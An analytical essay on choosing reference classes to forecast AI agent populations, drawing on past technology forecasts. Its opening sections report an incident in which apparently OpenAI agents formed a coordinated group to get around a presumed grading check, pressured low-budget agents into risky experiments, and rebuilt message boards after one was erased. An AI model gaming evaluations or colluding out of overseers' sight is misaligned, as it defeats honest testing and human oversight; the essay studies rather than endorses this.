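Some of the group's experiments could ruin a volunteer's chance of completing its task. The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours, another pressed it, saying that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, but the agent that first proposed one series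 of experiments abandoned its attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so their sacrifices are weak evidence of antlike devotion. Agents with almost nothing to lose need very little concern for others to volunteer. Under the version of Hamilton's rule for rewards, an agent helps if wb > c, where w is the weight it puts on others' results, b is what the others gain and c is what it gives up. As an invented example, suppose an experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, so that b is 3 expected passes. A volunteer with a 60 percent chance of passing would give up 0.6 of a pass and should agree only if w is above 0.2, while a volunteer with a 3 percent chance should agree if w is above 0.01.

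Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding, that is, using the others' discoveries while working only for themselves, although agents did prefer work that might help with their own tasks. Agents rarely made explicit trades. In one trade, two agents each agreed to watch over something the other needed.

### A shared mistake and a sudden decline

The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI would check their answers in a particular way, and much of their work rested on that belief. They spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. They had taken the idea from the same published paper. About 95 percent of them ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

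The group did correct some of its errors. One agent predicted, from very little evidence, when a technical interruption would recur, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. The agents could observe the interruptions directly, but could learn little about how their work would be marked before they submitted it.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. They included the last of the eleven agents that an AI analysis had rated the most important coordinators of the largest project. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. Activity fell sharply, but the group had lost many ordinary members along with its coordinators, so nobody can tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

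The remaining agents kept working together. A new coordinator was active on July 13, the day the agents began to sign their messages, and agents that found the board later signed theirs too. The first agents' messages could guide others after the first agents were gone, much as one termite's work guides the next termite.

### Limits of the investigation

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents under investigation had used. These analysts made mistakes that took the investigators time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

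The investigators also searched all the transcripts for team structures but had little time to use the results. Their estimates of the coordinator's share of assignments compare counts from two different methods. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The data covered just over 90 percent of the activity on the main board up to July 13. The number of messages and the order of events are therefore fairly reliable, but claims about agents' motives or how well they worked together are less certain.

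### Swarm, tribe or organization?

Commentators have described the July agents, and groups like them, in at least six ways. Most of these commentators already knew what had happened, so a fair test of each description is what a forecaster using it in June would have expected.

The agents called themselves a swarm. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) writes that a swarm has no leaders and that each member responds to its neighbours. A forecaster who expected a swarm could have predicted the rush into one project on July 11, but not the coordinators or the founder's handover to a successor.

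Calling the agents a "colony" leads to much the same forecast. *Ant Colonies in the Machine* (Houston, 2026) uses ants to explain a separate case, in which OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. Houston expects agents to follow earlier agents' trails and gather around whatever works, with nobody in charge. The July agents followed such trails, but some also took orders. Giansiracusa uses "colony" to make a point about capability, which is little help in forecasting how agents will organize.

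Morris prefers "tribe". He argues that people first learned to copy their peers, then to make sacrifices for shared ideals, and finally to maintain institutions that outlast their members. A forecaster using this model might have predicted the shared commands, the volunteers and the signatures. Morris says the agents went through the same steps in the same order as humans, but this is hard to establish because the founder handed its work to a successor on July 9, the same morning that agents first volunteered for risky experiments. A forecaster thinking of tribes might also have expected the agents to be suspicious of outsiders, but newcomers joined projects almost at once.

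Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* says the agents built an organization with a "sprawling hierarchy" and a new boss. That description would have been a good forecast of delegation, but it suggests more central control than the evidence supports. The boss sent only about a tenth of assignments, and most of the 30 sampled agents had never received work from it, even indirectly.

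*NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) calls the group a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader, typically in Melanesia, who holds no office and has to keep winning followers through persuasion and generosity. The term fits the coordinator better than "boss" does, because the coordinator could not compel anyone and its share of assignments fell as others became active. But the group undertook its largest project as the coordinator's role shrank, when a forecaster relying on the big-man comparison might have expected the group to weaken.

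Policy Tensor finds it puzzling that a hierarchy formed among practically identical agents. Part of the answer may be that agents running on the same model took different roles because they had different amounts of computing budget left. The coordinator had far more left than the founder, and the recruiters were long-running agents that looked for volunteers among agents nearly out of budget.

The last description comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them live in constant strife. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) warn that agents could end up in a "digital state of nature" where nothing reliably enforces reasonable norms. Their warning is about future populations that mix agents with different values and owners. The July agents don't test it because, as Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the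 swarm?*, they were "one population with one owner". As a forecast for July, it would have been poor, because the agents mostly cooperated although none of them could enforce anything. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

### How the five comparisons did

The table shows how well each comparison would have guided a forecaster who knew in advance that the agents had one owner and similar tasks, that nearly all ran on one model, and that they would be able to exchange messages. A comparison is right if it would have led that forecaster to expect what happened, wrong if it would have suggested the opposite, and silent if it would have given no guidance.

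| What happened | Firm | Insect colony | Microbial consortium | Market | Software ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same task formed teams | Right | Silent | Wrong | Silent | Silent |
| Agents gave away help and discoveries | Silent | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Silent |
| Some agents assigned work, and others passed it on | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Silent |
| Agents took on different roles | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
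| Agents often followed rules nobody could enforce | Wrong | Silent | Silent | Wrong | Silent |
| Some agents risked their own task for the group | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Silent |
| Agents duplicated one another's work | Right | Right | Silent | Silent | Right |
| The group shared a false belief | Silent | Silent | Silent | Wrong | Right |

Some of these marks are debatable, and the totals depend on how one divides the events. Specialization doesn't help in choosing among the five comparisons, because all of them predict it. The table omits the decline because its cause is unknown.

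Firms were the best guide to how the agents were structured. The coordinator's stated concern was duplicated effort, which human managers also deal with when they divide up a large job. Garicano's reason for having managers didn't apply, though, since the coordinator ran on the same kind of model as the agents it directed. Firms were a worse guide to why the agents obeyed, because they had no salary to lose.

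A forecaster using insect colonies as the reference class would have correctly predicted the agents' generosity and sacrifice, but the agents did not behave this way for the reasons ants do. Policy Tensor argues that biology cannot explain the group because no process of selection shaped it. No selection took place during the five days in July, but training had already shaped the model, and OpenAI suspects that training agents to take tasks from other agents made them deferential. Knowing about that training would have given a forecaster a better reason to expect deference than the agents' resemblance to ants.

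The microbial comparison failed because bacteria that need the same food often fight, whereas agents with the same task formed teams. Food runs out, but a discovery about the test could help every agent that read it, and one agent's success took nothing from another. Forecasters should therefore check whether similar agents need the same scarce resource before predicting conflict between them.

Markets have the most wrong marks, but this is weak evidence against markets as a reference class, because the agents had a single owner and no money or property to exchange. A forecaster who checked what trade requires would not have used a market here. Software ecosystems gave no guidance on most points because packages have no goals. But a forecaster who thought of monoculture would have expected that agents sharing a model and a source could all be wrong together.

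### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, also lets a large population communicate, but under quite different conditions. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) discusses it as part of a wider change in which AI systems run more and more social media accounts and talk to one another, so people are unsure what the conversations are about or why they are happening.

Moltbook's agents have different users and no common task, so there is no large job for a coordinator to divide. One agent's discovery may interest the others without helping them reach a goal. A forecaster who considered whether agents share a goal would therefore expect less delegation and fewer sacrifices on Moltbook than among the July agents, even if Moltbook had far more members.

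Moltbook is also harder to interpret than the July case, because users may be steering their agents. Nobody at OpenAI told the July agents to form a group, and the investigators could read the reasoning behind the agents' messages.

### Why one incident is weak evidence

The agents on the board in July were not a random sample even of the agents taking the test. If tens of thousands of agents were running, meaning at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. These agents were therefore inclined to break rules and had a reason to want help. Agents with solvable tasks might have ignored the board or reported it.

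The 1,200 agents also aren't 1,200 separate observations, because they read the same messages and copied one another. The group might have had a different structure if the founder's successor had arrived with a small budget or kept its plans to itself. For a forecaster estimating how often such groups develop coordinators, this is a single case. People investigated it because of the harm it did, and groups that formed and achieved nothing would probably have attracted much less attention.

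There is better evidence that OpenAI's agents tend to set up message boards. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been doing so since at least May. Agents were using another board in June, and one transcript from it seems to describe an agent coordinating others. OpenAI erased that board on July 6, and agents had made new ones within days. But all these agents came from one company and may have had similar training, so the pattern may not hold for other companies' models.

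This single case shows that agents running on the same model can form a hierarchy without a designer, and these agents did so in less than a day. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to start many separate populations, vary the model, the budgets and the difficulty of the tasks, and count how many populations develop coordinators.

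## Technology forecasts that used the wrong reference class

Researchers have not yet observed enough populations of AI agents to know which reference classes forecast them well. Older technology forecasts are easier to judge because enough time has passed to check them. In the 1990s, computer scientists and companies expected large numbers of software agents to trade with one another, as people do. Energy modellers expected solar power to get cheaper slowly, like much of the energy system. Nuclear planners expected bigger reactors to cost less per unit of capacity, as bigger power stations once had.

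### Software agents that would trade

In January 1994 the Californian company General Magic announced Telescript, a technology for sending small programs across networks to run errands on other computers. General Magic's *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994) listed jobs for these agents, from sorting mail to shopping. AT&T launched PersonaLink, a network for them, that September. Another General Magic paper, *Mobile Agents*, set out a vision of an electronic marketplace open to such programs. *Back to the Future*, a later insider account by spellboundproductions, describes hopes for "legions of agents" that would travel the world for their users and deal with one another.

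Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built a small market of this kind. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, described a website where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. The user set a deadline and a price limit, and chose how the agent would bargain. An "anxious" buying agent raised its offer at a steady rate, while a "cool-headed" one started slowly and sped up. If both started at $10 and could go up to $20, the anxious agent would offer $15 halfway to the deadline and the cool-headed one about $12.50. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reported that about 200 people used a version of the system for six hours.

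The boldest forecast came from IBM's research division, where Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, expected billions of agents to be trading information and services within a decade. An agent might buy network capacity and data, process the data, and sell the result to another agent. They expected agents to pay even for services that were free to people, such as web searches, because agents wouldn't look at the advertisements. Market analysts were enthusiastic too. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, a 1999 review, describes a report by the firm Ovum that "wildly speculated" about how large the market for agents would be by 2000.

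Kephart and colleagues named the world economy as their reference class. It already reconciles the conflicting needs of billions of people without central control, so they thought it plausible that a similar economy could do the same for an even larger number of agents. Chavez and Maes started with a narrower model, the classified advertisement. Both groups of forecasters took the mechanism of a human market and replaced the people with programs.

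Kephart and colleagues also warned that it would be dangerous to assume that theories about human traders apply to software. They simulated software traders to find out how they would behave. In one simulation, five sellers offered the same product, which cost nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter checked two, and half checked all five. Each buyer had a maximum price between zero and, say, $1. Each seller's program set the price that would earn it the most until a rival changed its price.

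The programs undercut one another until the price reached about 2 cents, then raised it to 50 cents and started again. The cheapest seller attracts 65 of every 100 buyers, and at 2 cents nearly all of them buy, which brings in about $1.25. A seller that charges 50 cents keeps only the 5 buyers who check no other shop. Half of them are willing to pay that much, which also brings in $1.25. Below 2 cents, a seller therefore earns more by charging 50 cents than by undercutting.

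Real online shops did not behave this way. The Wall Street Journal's *No Comparison* (October 2000) examined why shopping programs hadn't set off the brutal price wars people had predicted. Part of the reason is that the programs' designers had trouble getting free access to every seller's price, which the simulation had assumed.

The consulting firm Andersen Consulting introduced BargainFinder in 1995. A user named a music CD, and the program looked up its price at nine or more online shops. A third of the shops blocked it, many because they did not want to compete on price alone. About as many smaller shops asked to join. A later program, Jango, got around the blocking by sending each request from the user's browser, so it looked like an ordinary visit. Programmers still had to hand-write much of the code for reading each shop's pages.

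Human shoppers face neither obstacle. They can read any price tag, and a shop that turned them away would have no customers. They can also make binding purchases. *Have data, will travel*, a 1994 Economist article, pointed out that agents would need money or credit and some kind of power of attorney to do the same. It said the technology required both effective agents and "an environment friendly to them". The human economy had long provided such an environment for people, so forecasters could easily take it for granted.

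In *The Cost of Rational Agency*, Moss raised a different objection to IBM's plans. He argued that agents designed to maximize a precisely defined benefit would suit only situations that nobody had ever observed, and that systems of them could hardly grow large. He also argued that a model of a market didn't need such agents. If he was right, IBM had adopted economists' idealized model of traders as well as the market.

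Telescript failed commercially. *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (Los Angeles Times, April 1996) reported that AT&T was considering closing PersonaLink, the only commercial service that used Telescript, because it had attracted little business. AT&T later closed it, and devices that ran General Magic's Magic Cap software sold poorly. Researchers kept working on programs that move from computer to computer, but Vigna (2004) listed ten reasons they had failed.

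Price comparison survived on websites where shoppers still made the decisions. RetailWire's *Shopper Sites Beyond Compare* reported that the largest comparison site, Shopping.com, expected about $70 million a year in commissions from online merchants on sales of roughly $1 billion, so merchants were willing to pay around 7 percent for customers. Because the site earned its money from sellers, its interests differed from those of an agent that works only for a buyer.

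### Was the class wrong, or only the date?

Kephart and colleagues forecast billions of trading agents within a decade. There were not billions by 2010, when that decade ended, so the forecast was wrong as stated. They were right about some details. For example, they expected sellers to leave price-setting to software, and German petrol stations later did so.

It is harder to say whether the human economy was the wrong reference class. Language-model agents can read web pages and bargain in ordinary language, so effective agents now exist. A friendly environment exists only in part, since digital credentials that would let agents verify one another are still largely a proposal. Most of the detailed evidence on how agents bargain also comes from simulated markets. If agents with different owners eventually trade in great numbers, the forecasters of the 1990s will have been right about the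 outcome but will have expected it decades too early.

Forecasters could not have used the human economy to predict when software agents would begin trading. It shows what traders do once they can understand offers and make binding deals, but not how long programmers will need to build software that can do these things, or when shops will give that software access. To estimate those times, a forecaster in 1994 needed a second reference class, such as earlier technologies that had depended on many companies adopting the same standard.

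The human economy may also be a misleading reference class now that capable agents exist. Kephart and colleagues imagined a wide variety of small automated businesses, but many of today's agents run on a few shared models. Sellers that share a model can arrive at the same high price without communicating.

### Solar power as a slow-changing part of the energy system

Climate policy relies on large computer models of the energy system, and these need assumptions about future costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. The actual figure was 15 percent. Small differences in a yearly rate add up over a decade:

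| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

The modelling teams published these results in 2014, when several years of the fall had already happened.

The reference class is easier to see in an official US forecast. According to ASME's *Solar Momentum Can’t Be Stopped, Experts Report*, the government's energy outlook of December 1999 put solar panels in a catch-all category with hydroelectric dams, geothermal plants, wood and waste, and forecast that the category would grow by less than 1 percent a year until 2020. A forecast for such a mixed group is almost no help in predicting the growth of its smallest members. If solar made up a thousandth of the category and grew by 44 percent a year, it would add only 0.04 percentage points to the category's growth.

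Dams and solar panels both supply electricity without burning fossil fuel, but engineers design each dam for one valley and may wait years to apply what they learned to the next one. Solar manufacturers make panels in large numbers and can apply each improvement to the next batch.

Wright's law describes how experience of this kind relates to cost. If X is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made and C is the cost of one unit, then

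C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−b),

where C₀ and X₀ are the values at the start and b measures how quickly costs fall. With b at 0.32, costs fall by 20 percent each time total production doubles. The same b can lead to very different yearly declines. Way and colleagues put the average growth of solar energy at 44 percent a year over three decades. At that rate, production doubles in about 23 months and costs fall by 11 percent a year. In an industry that grows by 2 percent a year, doubling takes 35 years and costs fall by only 0.6 percent a year. A modeller who underestimates growth will therefore underestimate the fall in cost, even with the right value of b.

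Many modelling teams used Wright's law, but they combined it with limits on how fast countries could install solar panels and with "floor costs", below which the modelled cost could never fall. They added these limits because their models calculate the cheapest path with the whole future specified in advance, and would otherwise show solar power growing faster than any real society could build it. But the teams had little evidence about where to put the limits. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

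Later forecasts also tended to be too cautious. In a comparison of 150 scenarios from 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs, described in pv magazine, a few scenarios tracked the fall in solar prices from 2020 to 2022. None anticipated the plunge that followed, when the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, collapsed. No forecaster could have predicted the timing of that collapse from a reference class. The long run of errors in one direction is stronger evidence of a wrong reference class, because bad luck would have produced some forecasts that were too optimistic.

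In the modellers' defence, they present their results as projections rather than forecasts, although governments use them in planning. Their projections were also more accurate for established technologies such as fossil fuels, where the assumption of slow change was correct.

### Nuclear power and the promise of size

For much of the twentieth century, power companies made electricity cheaper by building bigger steam plants. Size helps because a container's volume grows faster than its surface. A boiler twice as long, wide and high needs about four times as much metal for walls of the same thickness, but holds eight times the volume. A nuclear reactor also makes steam to drive a turbine, so planners had good reason to expect bigger reactors to cost less per kilowatt of capacity.

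France acted on this expectation more consistently than any other country. It built 58 reactors of one general type, starting with a 900-megawatt American design and moving to 1,300 and then 1,500 megawatts. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the larger size was meant to counter rising costs, but costs kept rising. The average time to build a reactor rose from 63 months in the first series to 126 in the last. The cost per kilowatt, in constant 1998 francs, rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 14,500 for the final reactors, roughly three and a half times the 1974 figure.

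According to Grubler, building larger steam plants in general had stopped reducing costs after the late 1960s, because the added complexity cancelled the savings. France ordered the first of these reactors between 1970 and 1973, so its planners were relying on economies of scale that had lasted for decades but had recently ended.

Bigger reactors needed more complicated building sites, and new designs brought new technical problems. French companies also replaced more and more of the American design with their own, so builders could reuse less of what they had learned. Another bad forecast, of electricity demand, made matters worse. In 1973 an official commission expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but the country used 430. France had ordered more reactors than it needed and then stretched out construction, partly to keep its skilled workers employed.

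Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors and had to estimate them from the state utility's annual construction spending. The estimated increase ranged from three to just over four times, depending on the assumptions. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used official accounts that became public in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Like those studies, it found that larger reactors cost more, but it also found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. French planners were thus right to repeat one design, but making each new series bigger was a mistake.

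Costs in the United States were even further from expectations. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared utilities' estimates with the actual construction costs of 75 reactors. The figures are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt and exclude the cost of borrowing.

| Construction began | Reactors | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 612 | 1,279 | 109% |
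| 1968–69 | 26 | 741 | 2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 829 | 2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 1,220 | 3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 1,263 | 4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 1,630 | 4,377 | 169% |

The utilities did raise their estimates. The last group expected to pay more than the first group had actually paid, but costs kept rising, and it paid well over twice its estimate. French forecasters also lagged but corrected themselves sooner. In 1976 the state utility projected a cost below 6,500 francs per kilowatt for 1985. Two years later it raised the figure to about 7,800, almost exactly Grubler's estimate of the actual cost. In the 1990s, however, French projections did not reflect the problems with the last series.

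People still disagree about whether nuclear power inherently gets more expensive with experience. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, calls that an extraordinary claim. CBO notes that a Japanese utility built two reactors in the mid-1990s at close to the manufacturers' estimates, which is some evidence for the institute's view. Grubler attributes most of the increase in French costs to reactor size and changing designs, and thinks safety improvements played a small part. The dispute matters a great deal for energy policy but less for choosing a reference class, because a forecaster who assumed that bigger plants would be cheaper was wrong on either account.

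### Three kinds of mismatch

| Error | What looked alike | What differed | Closest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on surface likeness | Programs and people both bid, bargained and shopped | Programs couldn't read most offers, and shops could shut them out | Communication cost, enforcement |
| Matching on purpose | Dams and solar panels both supplied electricity | Manufacturers could add and improve panels far faster | Entry and exit, unit of selection |
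| Keeping a class after its causes had changed | Reactors and older steam plants both boiled water to drive turbines | Complexity had overtaken the savings from size | Member similarity, communication cost |

The features fit software agents better than they fit power stations. A solar panel has no goals and can't follow orders, so goal sharing and enforcement don't apply to it. For reactors, member similarity corresponds to standardization. Builders could use what they had learned when they repeated a design, but they lost some of that advantage with each new one. Communication cost corresponds more loosely to complexity, because it covers only the complexity that comes from coordinating more people and components.

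It is especially tempting to choose a reference class by surface likeness when software uses human language. Brown and Duguid's *The Social Life of Information* opens its chapter on software agents with Eliza, a 1966 program that replied to people like a therapist. According to folklore, many users confided in it because they thought they were talking to a person. But a program that can carry on a short conversation may be unable to do anything else a therapist does, and a 1990s program that could raise a bid couldn't do most of what a trader does.

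This case also shows that the list of six features is incomplete. The features describe how members of a population relate to one another, and using them assumes that the members can do what the forecast requires, which the shopping agents of the 1990s couldn't. A forecaster should check ability before considering the features, and perhaps recheck it often, since the ability of AI agents is changing quickly.

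Forecasters can make all three errors with AI agents. Expecting OpenAI's July agents to behave like bees because they called themselves a swarm relies on surface likeness. A team of agents that writes software has the same purpose as a company's software department, but the company can copy agents at almost no cost and can't copy employees, so the department may be a poor guide to how the team will grow. Causes can also go out of date within a year. Anthropic's groups of four agents mostly failed to pool what each member knew, but groups running the newer Mythos 5 usually succeeded. A forecaster who had concluded from the older groups that agents can't pool information would have had to revise that view as soon as the model changed.

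### Hindsight and the record of technology forecasts

These three forecasts are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often a borrowed reference class misleads forecasters. When a reference class works, the forecast soon seems obvious and people rarely write about the class behind it. To estimate the failure rate fairly, someone would have to select the forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

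Critics can also easily assign forecasters a reference class they never used. Kephart and colleagues stated theirs, and Grubler documents the French planners' hopes for larger reactors. The evidence about the solar modellers is less direct. The 1999 US outlook did group solar panels with dams, but many later modelling teams used Wright's law, a rule about learning in manufacturing. The claim that these teams treated solar power as slow-changing infrastructure is an interpretation of the limits they added, which some of them might describe as a precaution against absurd results.

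A better test is to go back to many past dates and make forecasts with only the information available then. Way and colleagues describe a test of this kind for Wright's law, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The method gives a range of likely costs as well as a single figure. The single figure was often wrong, but the errors were about as large as the method had predicted, however far ahead the forecast was.

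The test does not give a failure rate for technology forecasts in general. It covers costs, which are easier to measure than whether agents have formed a hierarchy. It also requires long price records, which excludes products that failed in their first few years. Forecasts from Wright's law also depend on future production. When Way and colleagues checked their forecasts for solar, wind and batteries, they used the actual production figures, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

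The evidence on whether method matters is mixed. Wright's law and a simpler rule, that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, have been about equally accurate. Models with more inputs, such as patents and research spending, risk fitting chance patterns in past data, and nobody has tested them properly. The difference in accuracy between simple trends and detailed energy models was much larger. In 2010 forecasters published an estimate of solar costs in 2020 that used Wright's law, an outside-view method, instead of a detailed model of the energy system. According to Way and colleagues, it was far more accurate than any projection that energy modellers or the International Energy Agency made at the time.

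The same rule would have failed badly for French reactors. Capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt to 66, or roughly six doublings. If each doubling had cut costs by 20 percent, the last reactors would have cost about a quarter as much per kilowatt as the first, but Grubler estimates that they cost about three and a half times as much. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a technology belongs to the minority that do before using Wright's law.

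For solar and nuclear power, the technology's own history was the best guide to choosing a reference class. Solar costs had been falling for decades by 2010, and by the late 1970s French planners could see that reactors were taking longer to build and costing more than they had expected. The people who forecast an economy of software agents in 1994 had no such history, which is partly why they turned to the human economy.

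## Choosing and combining reference classes, with a worked forecast

Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Shulman, has disagreed since at least 2005 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, about whether past cases can guide forecasts of something new.

### Reference class tennis

In an email discussion that October, Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought the method needed cases almost as alike as repeated throws of one die. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons need far less similarity. He said that even for an event that supposedly resembles nothing else, a forecaster could collect earlier predictions of such events and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered, in the same text, that if no class is obvious, a forecaster can't make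 one up and call it an outside view.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, named arguments over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". In the example, two people took an outside view of the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky usually means an explosion in machine intelligence. One blogger put it in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true, and so dismissed it. Hanson put it in the class of rare jumps to faster growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, which suggests that another jump could come.

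*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes the two at length. Hanson argues that it is far too easy to invent new theories about things we know little about, so we should rely on concepts that have already worked on familiar things. He thinks categories deserve more trust once "a substantial intellectual community" has found them useful, though he doesn't claim that there is one true analogy. His later post *Vet Abstractions* adds ways to test a concept, such as collecting examples and checking which of its claims hold for them. Hanson says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they fail to do this.

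Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works for problems that closely resemble past ones, but fails where the underlying causes have changed. For new things he recommends a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. He also complains that forecasters who rely on one favourite reference class give answers that are too precise. He doubts, for example, that anyone can know that the economy will take between a month and a year to double in its next growth phase.

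Hanson's rule would help a forecaster reject some ideas about AI agents. Researchers had tested diffusion of responsibility in people before anyone applied it to teams of agents, but "digital superorganism" has no such record. Firms, insect colonies, microbial consortia, markets and software ecosystems have all been studied closely, so they all pass his test, and the rule gives no way to choose among them. Yudkowsky's rule supports the conclusion that agents sharing a model may fail together, but it hardly helps predict whether they will form a hierarchy.

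*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends combining several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific to the case. Someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, then adjust if they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour. Kahneman also advises consulting several classes, but he treats disagreement between them as a reason to think harder, and averaging can hide that disagreement.

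### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that people stop using the phrase "outside view". His list of things he had heard people call by that name includes extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. One well-known forecast of AI progress appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, and he thought the name gave the other methods a reputation they didn't deserve.

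He asks people to name the method they are using. He uses "analogy" to mean something like a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that definition, all five comparisons for AI agents are analogies.

A critical reviewer of the post replied that words like "truth" and "capitalism" are still useful even though people misuse them, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. For a forecast about agents, the milder proposal seems enough, as long as the forecaster says whether a number comes from counted cases or from judgment.

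Kokotajlo also warns against combining inside and outside views using weights chosen by intuition. He says that neither forecasting tournaments nor Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying them, supports this method. A forecaster who combines analogies for AI agents has to choose weights in much the same way, so the resulting forecast can't be as authoritative as Flyvbjerg's statistics on railways. It is mainly useful for showing which judgments the answer depends on.

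### An experiment with structured analogies

There is some evidence that analogies improve forecasts when people use them systematically. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts where necessary and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

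Some experts just chose an outcome. Others listed similar cases, rated each one's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and matched each case's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome of the case rated most similar as the forecast. In the takeover example, one expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover bid had succeeded at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that this bid would too.

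| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts without analogies | 32% |
| Experts with structured analogies | 46% |
| – with one analogy | 38% |
| – with two or more | 56% |
| – with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The evidence is modest because it covers only eight conflicts. The experts also weren't randomly assigned to groups, and those who could think of several analogies may have known more. But years of experience in managing conflicts didn't improve the results, so general expertise probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

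The fixed rule helped too. Experts who had listed analogies were right 42 percent of the time when they made their own predictions. In 22 cases their predictions contradicted their analogies, and 25 percent of those predictions were correct, compared with 45 percent for the rule.

Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, and these were right 39 to 40 percent of the time, less often than using the closest analogy alone. So the second analogy may have helped mainly by giving the expert a better one to choose. But the experiment scored choices of a single outcome, not probabilities, so it doesn't show that a weighted average of probabilities across reference classes would do worse.

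A later test found a much larger benefit from pooling. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2019) asked business students to choose which of five answers gave the share of its scientific objectives that a disguised space mission would achieve. Students working alone were right 23 percent of the time without analogies and 27 percent with them, while 57 percent of groups that discussed their analogies were right. However, only eight groups took part, and their members had already considered the question. The groups also met for three hours, whereas the individual tasks took five and fifteen minutes. Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration.

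### Are agent populations a new kind of thing?

The case for setting all five comparisons aside is that populations of AI agents are something new. Lee and colleagues argue that AI agent societies should be studied as distinct from both larger collections of single agents and simulations of human society. They require such a society to have four properties: individualized objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity.

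Existing systems have only some of these features. The simulated society of 10,000 agents was large, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. Simulated markets give agents competing goals but often contain only two agents. Automated trading on stock exchanges has scale, rules and competing goals, but the programs follow fixed strategies, so Lee and colleagues regard it as a society of trading firms rather than of agents.

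Forecasters can accept Lee and colleagues' argument and still use comparisons. Lee and colleagues themselves use microeconomics, the study of institutions and organization theory to explain why the four properties matter. A new kind of population can still share particular causes with an old one. Their definition also excludes teams that serve one goal, so it gives no reason to treat a single company's team of agents as a new kind of society.

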